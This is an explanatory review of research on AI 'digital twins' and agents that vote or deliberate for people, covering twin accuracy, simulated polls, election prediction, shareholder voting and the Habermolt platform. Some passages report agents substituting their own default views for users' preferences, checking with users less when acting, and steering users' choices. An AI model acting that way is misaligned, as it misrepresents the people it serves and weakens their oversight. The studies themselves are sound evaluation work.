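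The twins also tended to behave as published research would predict, even when the people they copied didn't. In two studies of the default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, people showed the effect for a green energy plan but not for organ donation. The twins showed a strong effect for organ donation, which is the textbook example, and none for green energy. In another study, reminding people to think about accuracy did not reliably change their willingness to share false headlines over true ones. The reminder made the twins more discerning, as earlier research had found for people.

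This is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of these experiments. The same problem affects the early tests of digital twins, since twins that repeat textbook findings will look accurate wherever people behave as the textbook says. Repeating those findings would help less with a new question about a particular street, which nobody has studied.

### Newer models and longer records

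The main results come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 at its least random setting, which reached a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour, did worse.

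Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, likewise found that newer models didn't reduce the errors in simulated polls. But models have improved quickly since then, and those in the Columbia study are all older than the leading ones of late 2026. The results are good evidence that moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't fix the problem, though they are weaker evidence about models that reason much better about what a record implies.

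Such models would still be limited by what is in the record. To estimate that limit, Peng and colleagues used XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that has to learn from other people's answers to a question before it can predict anyone's. Even with answers from 650 people and the full records, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. Personality scores and arithmetic tests may not reveal much about what someone thinks of luxury goods or online advertising. A better method might predict more accurately from the same records, so 0.29 isn't a firm upper limit.

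Without seeing anyone's answers to the new question, the twins ranked people as well as XGBoost did after learning from about 180 participants. They matched its accuracy after it had learned from about 75. Twins could save a researcher money in an early test of an idea, but their answers aren't good enough to submit in anyone's name.

Length wasn't what the records lacked. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record produced twins that did about as well.

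### When the record covers the same topic

A person's record was much more useful in a smaller study that interviewed people about the same subjects it tested their twins on. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. A chatbot interviewed them about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning (the rules on what can be built where), and they also answered a questionnaire.

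One task was to predict people's current beliefs, such as whether they thought more accurate technology would increase support for cameras. The other was to predict their views in a new situation, for example if the police kept footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem. A prediction about a new situation counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

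| | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| People asked again after two weeks | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best AI system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Random answers | 51.9% | 43.1% |

A Qwen model whose prompt repeated the most relevant parts of the interview did best on current beliefs. It closed about 60% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on new situations, where it closed just under 40% of the gap. The figures for people's consistency are rough because they come from only 13 people.

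Li and colleagues then varied the information they gave GPT-4o. With only a person's demographic background, it was right about 58.5% of their current beliefs. The person's own interview on the topic raised this to 74.7%. An interview with the same person on a different topic left accuracy at 58.6%, so someone's views on zoning barely helped the model predict their views on cameras. Another person's interview on the right topic didn't help either. GPT-4o was then right about 39.3% of new situations, compared with 63.1% with the person's own interview and 39.8% with only demographic facts.

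These results fit the Columbia study, in which most of the record had little to do with the questions. They suggest that an assistant with one letter from Ana about Mill Street may predict her view better than one with her answers to 500 questions about her personality. The current-beliefs task was also fairly easy, because the answers the model had to predict came from the same conversation as the evidence. This made the task closer to relaying an answer than to predicting one.

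New situations were harder because the models tended to assume that people wouldn't change their minds. On healthcare, GPT-4o recognised whether a person's view would change only 49% of the time, but when it did detect a change, it got the direction right in 89% of cases. An assistant would make the same mistake if it knew Ana favoured the closure and kept ticking yes after the city announced that it would remove the bus stop outside her mother's flat. Accuracy on new situations stayed within one percentage point whether the models read five interview answers or the whole transcript.

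### Matching individuals and matching totals

Like the proxies in Jäger's immigration survey, twins can be wrong about many individuals and still get the total nearly right. So the accuracy of a simulated poll doesn't show whether any one person's twin is accurate or how many of the individual answers were wrong.

Simulated polls have a mixed record. One by Morris and colleagues came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, the simulation was off by as much as 12.8 points. The researchers published the work with Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Still, one finding is hard to dismiss on those grounds. If the twins' errors had been independent, going from 500 twins to 5,000 should have cut the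 error from 6.8 points to about 2. It fell only to 6.7, as one would expect if the twins shared a bias.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls, which surveyed no real people, with the results in 14 races. The simulated polls typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4.

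*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study by Jahn and colleagues in which ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini produced 21 sets of survey answers about meat substitutes. The simulated surveys became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's. High test-retest consistency therefore doesn't show that a twin is accurate.

The best results come from comparing options. The consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs used simulated shoppers to rate ideas for personal-care products that 9,300 people had already rated in 57 surveys, according to *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026). The simulation reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability in ranking the products. Its answers fell in too narrow a range to measure how much people liked any one product, according to *synthetic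 respondents*, a table of such studies. As in the comparisons between medical treatments, a bias that is the same for every option cancels out, so it matters little to a company choosing between ten toothpastes, but it would distort a council's count of how many residents support a single proposal.

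## AI predictions of how a citizen would vote

Parliaments vote on far more bills than most citizens have time to read. In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo, director of the Center for Collective Learning, proposes giving each citizen a digital twin that would vote on the bills for them. The twin would learn from questionnaires, from its user's corrections and, if the user agreed, from data such as reading habits and purchases. It would combine all this with information about a bill to predict how the user would vote. Users would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time.

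For now, Hidalgo wants only unofficial trials in which the votes have no legal effect. Adding up the predictions would show how much support a bill might have had in a direct vote, which people could compare with what parliament did. Websites already let citizens vote directly, but few use them. One of them, Decide Madrid, gave residents a say over €30 million of public spending in one round, yet only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo concludes that people already have enough ways to vote but lack the time and attention to use them.

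### The Brazilian experiment

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested a simple version of the idea on data from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw two policy proposals at a time, such as curbing tax evasion and privatising more state-owned companies, and said which they preferred. Most of the 67 proposals came from the programmes of the left-wing candidate Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the right-wing candidate Jair Bolsonaro. The data cover 8,719 choices by 267 people, who also gave details such as their age, sex, education and political orientation.

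The researchers fine-tuned six language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 7B, on the choices of half the participants. Each training example described a participant, listed two proposals and gave that person's choice. The models then predicted the other half's choices from only their demographics and political orientation. The models were given none of these participants' own choices, so they weren't yet the personal agents Hidalgo has in mind. LLaMA-2 predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

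A voter who picks a candidate has to accept a bundle of policies. The study therefore compared the models with a *bundle rule*, which predicts that left-wing participants will prefer proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives will prefer those from Bolsonaro's. It tested each of the six models on four kinds of choice, defined by the participant's orientation and whose proposal they chose. The models did better than the rule in 21 of the 24 cases. When left-wing participants chose Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The three exceptions all involved left-wing participants choosing one of Bolsonaro's proposals. But the 24 cases are not independent, because all the models learned from the same people and predicted the same people.

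Choices between two proposals from the same candidate are harder to predict, because a person's political orientation doesn't indicate which one they prefer. They also matter more for Hidalgo's plan, because an agent that could identify only its user's political orientation would offer little that voting for a party doesn't. The models predicted 65% to 77% of these choices correctly.

However, that result doesn't show that the models could tell one Lula supporter from another. The study doesn't report how often guessing the most common answer to each pair would have been right, so it's unclear how much the predictions reflected differences between individuals.

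When the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, most of the models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time. Before fine-tuning, they always chose whichever proposal came first. The models were also more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives and centrists, and for college-educated participants than for those without a college education, even after the researchers balanced the group sizes.

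### Estimating what everyone wants from a few people

Gudiño and colleagues also tested whether the models could help estimate the preferences of all 267 participants from a small sample. They measured each proposal's popularity by its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it won:

$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people chose proposal $i$ over proposal $j$. The researchers calculated win rates for the sample and for everyone, and squared the correlation between the two. The result, $R^2$, is 100% when the two sets of win rates are perfectly correlated.

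With a random sample of 5% of participants, $R^2$ was about 30%. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised it to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

The gain was so large for the small sample because 5% of the participants is only about 13 people. At about 33 choices each, they provide roughly 13 comparisons per proposal, so chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 14 percentage points. A model with information about which policies are generally popular can reduce this noise even if it has little information about any one person. Predictions helped more when they filled in further choices for people already in the sample. The researchers suspect this is because the model had some of the person's own choices to work from.

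These figures are for 267 volunteers, more of them left-wing than conservative, and are not direct evidence about Brazil. Win rates only compare proposals with one another, so they can't reveal a bias in favour of all of them. Such a bias could change the result of a yes-or-no vote on a single proposal.

### Newer models and other elections

The models in the Brazilian study are now very old. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes the same study with the same models, so it isn't a replication. Researchers have tried newer models on other elections.

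In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short profiles of 5,141 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020. The profiles covered race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. Claude predicted about 85% of the votes correctly, and so did Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model. This suggests that a better model can't predict votes much more accurately from such short profiles.

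Claude's estimate of Biden's overall share was 3.1 points off, but Claude underestimated his support by 10.6 points among men and by 10.8 points among people with at most a high-school education. Across three elections, its predicted gap between men and women was about three times too large. Repeating the question didn't correct these errors, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters.

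Telling the model more about voters sometimes made these group errors worse. Leaving out gender cut the largest error for men and women by 42%, with no significant loss of individual accuracy. But leaving out race made Claude underestimate Black voters' support for Biden by 18.5 points, whereas its estimate with race included was within one point. Telling the model not to under-represent the views of the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled the largest error for any racial group. Designers therefore can't assume that an agent should have every available fact, or that removing sensitive facts will make it fairer.

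A vote between two candidates is also unusually easy to predict. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared how several models and people ranked each pair of options. The average match was 84.5% for US presidential elections. In the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose among many local projects to fund, it was 28% for a practice vote in a survey and 5.7% for the real vote. The models' collective results matched people's much better than their individual ballots did, especially under counting rules that give different groups of voters a proportional say over the budget.

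In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models the backgrounds of survey respondents and came close to the 2021 Czech election result. They state that they don't assume the models were accurate about each person. The models' training data ran to at least October 2023, so it may have included the result. To check for this, the researchers separately asked the models to predict the result without giving them any profiles.

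### From policy views to a party

An agent with an exact record of its user's views on the issues still has to turn them into a vote. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested this step in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, using a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents had given their positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, on scales from 1 to 11, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and asked which party each person should vote for.

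They compared its advice with an *expert model*, which works much like a conventional voting-advice website. It gives each party a score for each voter:

$$\text{score}_j = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$, $w_i$ is how important the issue is to them, and $z_{ij}$ is where political experts place party $j$. A score of zero means complete agreement, and the expert model recommends the party with the highest score.

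Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, to 29% of the sample. The expert model would have recommended it to 20%, and 15% reported having voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to only 2%, compared with 5% under the expert model. The two models' recommendations matched for just under 70% of the sample.

A small disagreement about where a party stands can produce this kind of difference. Suppose a voter is at 9 on restricting immigration (importance 5) and at 6 on putting growth before the climate (importance 2). Party A is at 8 and 7 on these issues, and party B is at 10 and 9. Party A scores −7 and party B −11, so the voter should choose A. If a chatbot places A at 7 on immigration, A's score falls to −12 and the recommendation switches to B.

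Atkinson and Saproza suggest that something like this may have happened. If Gemini rates the centre-right CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, it will recommend the AfD to more voters who want less immigration. This would fit with most of the extra AfD recommendations going to people whom the expert model matched with the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. The AfD's name could also have appeared more often in Gemini's training data, or Gemini might weigh the issues by some other rule, such as favouring the party that takes the voter's side most strongly over the party closest to the voter. Some people may also have hidden an AfD vote from the survey. That could explain part of the gap between 29% and 15%, but not the gap between Gemini and the expert model, which doesn't use people's reported votes.

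The study doesn't establish which of the possible explanations for Gemini's answers is right, though asking Gemini to place the parties on the same scales would test the first. But it shows that a person's policy views alone don't determine their vote. The agent has to add its own assumptions about the parties and a way to weigh issues against each other, and errors in either could push thousands of users' votes in the same direction.

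Even so, Gemini's advice would have matched just over half the sample with a party closer to their views on the three issues, and about 12% with a more distant one. The gains were largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education. They would probably also find it hardest to notice that the advice leaned towards one party.

Testing a model's political leanings may not reveal how it will vote. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine models the official information booklets for 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. The models' positions on a general political questionnaire didn't predict the direction of their votes, although nine models are too few to rule out a connection.

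### Agents for small shareholders

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes trying out voting agents in shareholder votes. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf but know little about what they want. Some managers now let investors choose from a short list of voting policies, such as one that puts the environment first. In a pilot by the fund company Vanguard, only 2% of eligible investors took up the offer. An investor who cares about the climate but works in the oil industry may also find no policy that fits.

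Under the plan, each investor would answer questions when they join the fund and from time to time afterward. The questions would cover their background and topics likely to come up, with space to explain their reasons. A language model would then estimate the probability that each investor supports a given proposal. The fund would add up these estimates, weighting each by the investor's share of the money, and either split its votes in proportion or cast them all with the majority.

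The proposal leaves open whether to round each estimate to a yes or a no before adding them up. If every investor has a 60% chance of voting yes, rounding produces unanimous support, while adding up the probabilities produces 60% support. A fund that splits its votes should avoid rounding unless most of the estimates are close to 0% or 100%.

The proposal's main safeguard is a notice telling investors how their agent voted and why, so that they can correct its mistakes and update their preferences. It also calls for systems that outsiders can audit, and for checking the predictions against investors' real votes before relying on them. The notices alone may protect investors little, because those who ignored the offer of a voting policy will probably ignore many of the notices too.

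Fulay and colleagues hope that the agents could eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study each proposal. But an experiment by some of the same researchers, *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), gives reason for caution. It had models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans, either by predicting their votes or by judging what would serve them best over the long term. On contested issues, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own default view for 57% of the voters when it predicted their votes and 72% when it judged their long-term interests. Averaged across four models, the same change raised support for more immigration from 59% to 92%.

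On issues where experts mostly agree, such as vaccination, the same change moved votes towards the experts' view. But the models' default answers already matched that view, so the votes may simply have reflected those defaults again. The voters were invented, so there was no way to check what they would have thought after more study.

### Should people delegate their votes?

Agents would be a cheap way to let people take part in many more decisions, including people who currently don't vote. When few people vote, those who do can be unrepresentative, and even an imperfect agent might bring the result closer to what the whole electorate wants. Majumdar and colleagues found that AI votes restored the full-turnout result more effectively when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced voters chosen at random. However, these "abstainers" had voted in Aarau but had low digital skills,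 little interest in politics or little trust in institutions. Actual non-voters may be harder to predict, and some of them abstain on purpose.

One objection is that an agent needs data about its user's politics, which Gudiño-Rosero warns a government could use to monitor or manipulate citizens. Hidalgo proposes that people keep their data in personal stores and that algorithms run there, so that no company or government holds all of it. Gudiño-Rosero suggests collecting less data, since the Brazilian models improved estimates for the whole group using only basic facts about each person. That works for measuring public opinion, but an agent casting one person's vote needs to know much more about them. Neither proposal fully replaces the secret ballot, which makes votes hard to buy because voters can't prove how they voted. An agent that reports its votes to its user would give the user that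 proof.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a wrong vote. The law on delegating shareholder votes to AI is unsettled, and people can find it hard to challenge an algorithm's decision. Fulay and colleagues propose explanations and corrections, while Hidalgo would let users replace an algorithm they don't trust. Both would help with later votes, but a correction made after the count can't change the result. For a binding vote, users would need to see the agent's choice beforehand and have time to overrule it, which would take up some of the attention the agent was supposed to save.

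I think the most serious objection is that people who stop voting for themselves may stop thinking about the issues. Gudiño-Rosero calls this political deskilling. Fulay and colleagues reply that most small shareholders don't vote now, so they have little to lose, and an agent that explained a surprising vote might get them interested. Hidalgo likewise hopes that agents' votes would start debates. The reply is reasonable for shareholders but weaker for citizens who already follow politics and vote. Nobody has yet tested whether either group would pay more or less attention. Voting agents also don't replace discussion, in which citizens may change their minds or find a compromise, though some researchers are building agents to take part in discussions too.

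## Habermolt, a platform where agents join discussions for absent users

Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents discuss political, social and ethical questions for people who are not there. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and what happened when people used it. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions, and 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions, an average of about 15 each.

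Habermolt is meant to avoid the limits of citizens' assemblies, which are slow and expensive and have room for only a few dozen people. AI mediators can already combine the opinions of hundreds of participants into a joint statement, but each participant still has to read, write and return to the discussion. A Habermolt user can talk to an agent once and then have it take part on their behalf.

### From an interview to an opinion

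The agent first chats with its user, asking one question at a time about what they value. It writes what it judges worth keeping into a *memory*, a plain text document that the user can read and edit. People can also connect an agent they run themselves.

After that, the agent runs at an interval the user sets. Each time, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as the group's conclusion, and may propose one itself. It does all this without consulting the user. If the user instead sends the agent to a particular discussion, it first interviews them about that topic.

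The interview can influence the opinion it produces. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a discussion about banning social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Memory can introduce errors too. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a test of other software in which an assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject. The memory software recorded the recommendation as the user's preference, and all four agents in the test later bought audiobooks that matched it. Similarly, if Ana's agent remarked that quiet streets are good for cafés and she didn't reply, the remark could be recorded as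 her view on Mill Street.

### How the rankings produce a winner

Habermolt combines the agents' rankings using the *Schulze method*, a voting rule that compares the options two at a time. Suppose nine agents rank three statements about Mill Street: close it all weekend (A), close it on Sundays only (B), or keep it open and widen the pavements (C).

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
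| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Statement A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Every statement loses to one of the others, so these comparisons alone don't produce a winner. The Schulze method therefore counts indirect wins as well. A beats B and B beats C, which makes a chain from A to C. The strength of a chain is the smallest winning vote in it, which here is 6. C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A finishes above C. A also finishes above B, and therefore wins overall, because its direct win over B has a strength of 6 and B's only chain back to A, through C, has a strength of 5.

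The method requires every agent to rank every statement. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of each existing ranking, and the other agents can move it the next time their timers go off. The platform then recalculates the winner. Discussions therefore never have to wait for anyone, but if an agent doesn't return, its ranking can include positions it didn't choose. Someone could also manipulate the result by entering several agents or giving one an exaggerated position.

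### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues had no record of what users would have written themselves, so they measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were to one another. They used *cosine similarity*, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is 1 when the representations point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory alone and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

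Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of language models, didn't produce more varied opinions. Their opinions had an average similarity of 0.747. Agents with longer memories wrote very slightly more typical opinions, with a correlation of 0.15 between the length of an agent's memory and its opinion's similarity to the others.

Low and colleagues suspect that the model prior is replacing what the agents know about their users. That would fit the tests of digital twins, in which hundreds of a person's own answers made the twins little or no more accurate than demographics alone. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) also reports this result. Agents may also fail to use what they remember. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), even the best agents acted on at most two-thirds of the preferences they could correctly recall when asked.

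However, similarity doesn't measure error. Accurate opinions will be alike if most users hold the same view, and the average similarity would stay the same even if every opinion were posted under the wrong person's name. Similar wording can also hide disagreement, because opinions for and against closing Mill Street would share much of their vocabulary. The 36 agents that began with the same phrase could have made different claims after it, although it would be surprising if they all had.

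The comparison with interviews is also weaker than it appears from the two averages. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from memory alone. Low and colleagues argue that differences between the users can't fully explain the gap, but nobody assigned users or topics to interviews at random. People who do an interview probably care more about the subject and may have more unusual views on it. They may also have chosen subjects on which people differ more. An interview also supplies personal details, which make the wording more varied even when the agent would have guessed the same position without it.

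The finding about longer memories has similar problems, since people who tell their agents a lot may be unusually alike. Low and colleagues also say that almost all the agents in the discussion with the repeated phrase had a substantial memory, but their threshold for "substantial" was only 200 characters, about two sentences.

### Agents deciding whether they know enough

An agent that recognised when it was guessing could avoid much of this. Habermolt's agents can stay out of a discussion. If they join one but find no clear signal in their memory, they are instructed to write that they have no clear position.

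There is some evidence that a language model's confidence can indicate when it has enough information to answer for a person. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built digital twins of 88 paid survey-takers from their demographics and their answers to about 50 questions. A twin answered a new question only if the model gave its chosen answer a probability above 75%, and otherwise left it to the person. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1.48 points for their unused guesses at the other questions. Some of this difference may have come from the twins answering questions on which most people agree.

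*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) found a bigger improvement, but only on a small share of questions. Given people's demographics, GPT-4 correctly predicted their answers to two-way survey questions 63.5% of the time. On the 16% of questions where it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right 80.4% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when it was confident than when it wasn't. Current models may be much better at this than either. If Habermolt required that much certainty, agents would be kept out of most discussions, which would defeat much of the purpose of the timer.

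Agents may also be less cautious when acting than when asked about a decision. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, found that all ten models tested stopped to check with the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Habermolt's agents make their decision in the middle of a task, while working through a list of discussions to join.

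### Why few users correct their agents

Habermolt relies on users to catch their agents' mistakes. Once a week, it emails each user about the one unreviewed action by their agent that a separate language model estimates is most likely to misrepresent them. The email links to a page where the user can edit the opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it.

The email can miss some of the worst errors because the model checks each action against the agent's memory. It may detect an opinion that departs from the memory, but if the memory itself is wrong, as with the audiobooks, an opinion that matches it will look safe.

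Of the 91 users whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. This is little evidence of how often the agents were wrong, because the other 83 users may have been satisfied, may have noticed mistakes and not cared, or may never have looked. Low and Duys think that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. If so, users might make more corrections in a discussion with real consequences.

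Even users who check their agents may approve them too easily. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents that would answer questions about household energy for them. The participants corrected the agents' descriptions of them and tried the agents out, and ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when Fell put new questions to people and agents separately, the agents matched some people almost completely and others hardly at all. The agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed. Some people chose "neither" when asked to support or oppose a proposal, but no agent did. One proposal was to slow down electric-car charging when there was little renewable power, and every agent that took the opposite side from its user was in favour. Users could not have noticed this pattern because each saw only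 their own agent.

Users made few corrections on Habermolt. Low and colleagues examined 15 requests for a rewrite, about half of which followed an email about opinions that looked especially risky. Users often toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one complained that the text was too complicated to understand. The platform's instructions may have caused some of this, because agents must open with a clear claim, avoid words such as "however" and not present both sides. These rules were meant to prevent bland summaries, but they also remove the qualifications from a user's opinion.

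Rewriting didn't always solve the problem. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the point in its new version but still favoured world government, and the user gave up.

### Corrections that don't reach earlier opinions

When a user corrects an opinion, the agent usually updates its memory too, so later opinions should reflect the change. Opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay the same. Suppose Ana's agent wrongly believes that she would accept longer bus journeys in return for quieter streets, and has used this belief in 12 discussions about transport. If she corrects the opinion in one discussion, the other 11 still count towards those discussions' results until she finds and changes them herself, which takes longer the more discussions the agent has joined.

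This would be hard to fix because the memory is one continuous text, and the platform doesn't record which parts of it led to which opinion. Low and colleagues propose dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each to the opinions based on it. Deleting the entry about bus journeys could then flag all 12 opinions for review.

The platform would also need a record of why Ana made the change. If the agent misunderstood her, all 12 opinions were wrong from the start. If she changed her mind last week after learning about the bus stop outside her mother's flat, they were accurate when the agent wrote them, and she might not want them changed. Habermolt stores the same edit in both cases. Low and colleagues suggest asking users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind".

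People don't always know where their opinions came from. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to work with an AI agent that favoured one of two defensible options at each decision, chosen by a coin flip. The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, and more than half of them rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Similarly, a Habermolt user who reads a well-written opinion and decides it matches their own view may just have been persuaded by it. Some of Fell's participants said they preferred their agent's answer to the one they had given themselves.

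### Statements that people accept and statements that a council can use

Participants should recognise a winning statement as their own, and somebody should be able to act on it. Nobody would be offended by "Mill Street should be safe and welcoming for everyone", but the council couldn't act on it. "The council should close Mill Street to cars from 8am to 6pm on Sundays" is specific enough to act on, though Ana might object to it.

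Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten discussions, using two language models as judges. To measure acceptance, each judge read an agent's memory and opinion and decided whether the method's statement or a plain one suited that agent better. A single model wrote the plain statement from all the opinions. The judges also rated how specific each statement was, from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (reads like legislation).

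| Method | Preferred to plain statement (GPT judge) | Preferred to plain statement (Claude judge) | Specificity (GPT judge) | Specificity (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents write and rank | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Habermolt's statements were the most acceptable but were vague, even though its agents are told to rank vague statements low. The other method produced the most specific statements. Replacing the Schulze method with another way of combining the same rankings made little difference, so the vagueness probably comes from what the agents write and prefer, not from how the platform combines their rankings.

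The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. According to the GPT judge, specific statements lost most of their support. According to the Claude judge, they were almost as acceptable as Habermolt's own and nearly twice as specific, which would make them the better choice for most purposes. The two judges' average is 78% for Habermolt's statements and 57% for the specific ones, but this hides their disagreement, and ten discussions are too few to resolve it.

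Both judges also assessed how well a statement suited the agents, so a statement that suited an agent would have scored well even if the agent had misunderstood its user. Only the users can say whether they accept a statement, and human judges working from the same text might not do better. In Dong and colleagues' study, crowd workers who read people's profiles predicted their answers about as well as GPT-4 did (63% versus 62%).

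Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite Habermolt's winning statement to make it more specific. The rewrite would have to add details that no agent had ranked, such as the hours of the closure, so the agents would need to vote again on the new version.

### What a direct test of accuracy would need

To find out whether the agents represent their users, researchers would have to ask the users. They could choose users and discussions at random and have each user answer the question before seeing what the agent wrote, as Chan and colleagues did. Starting with opinions that users had reviewed or the weekly email had picked out would give a misleading error rate. The users should also answer again a couple of weeks later, to measure their test-retest consistency.

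The researchers could have the same model write opinions with an empty memory and with another user's memory as baselines. They could also assign topic interviews at random within the same discussions to learn whether the interviews make opinions more accurate as well as more varied. The test should include discussions that agents chose not to join, so the researchers can check whether the agents were right to stay out.

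Fell's participants readily approved of opinions, so asking users whether they approve isn't enough. A stricter test would show each user four opinions from the same discussion and ask which one their own agent wrote. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, and a bland opinion that anyone might accept would be hard to pick out. The test works only where users disagree, because accurate opinions from people who think alike would also be hard to tell apart.

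The test would also need many more people than have done topic interviews so far. With 33 opinions, the margin of error on the share that agents got right could reach 17 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points would take about 400 opinions, each from a different user, and Habermolt had fewer agents than that.

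## Google DeepMind's experiment with agents that speak for people on AI policy

Few people have time to discuss AI policy, and companies and governments can't always share the information a good discussion needs. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study that tested whether AI agents could hold the discussion on people's behalf.

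The agent first interviews a person about how to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, the priorities are asking for consent before using people's data, limiting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and letting people own their data and get paid for it. After two follow-up questions, the agent joins a discussion with four other agents. A separate AI system, the Policy Writer, drafts a budget after each round.

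The team had first tried a more open task, in which agents for simulated people wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed by the earliest point the discussion could end. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but also in another group's policy 69% of the time. Many of the rules were probably ones any group would have written. A budget makes disagreement harder to avoid, because more money for one priority means less for another.

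### What gave an agent more influence

The team ran 5,947 budget discussions with simulated people and randomly varied how each agent behaved. They measured influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one the simulated person had wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - g_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority $i$ and $g_i$ is the percentage in the group's budget. For example:

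| Priority | Person | Group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Limits on surveillance | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Less data | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Ownership | 10% | 20% | 10 |

The differences add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80. The group would have to move 20% of the money to match the person's budget. The formula halves the total because the differences count each move twice, once where the money leaves and once where it arrives.

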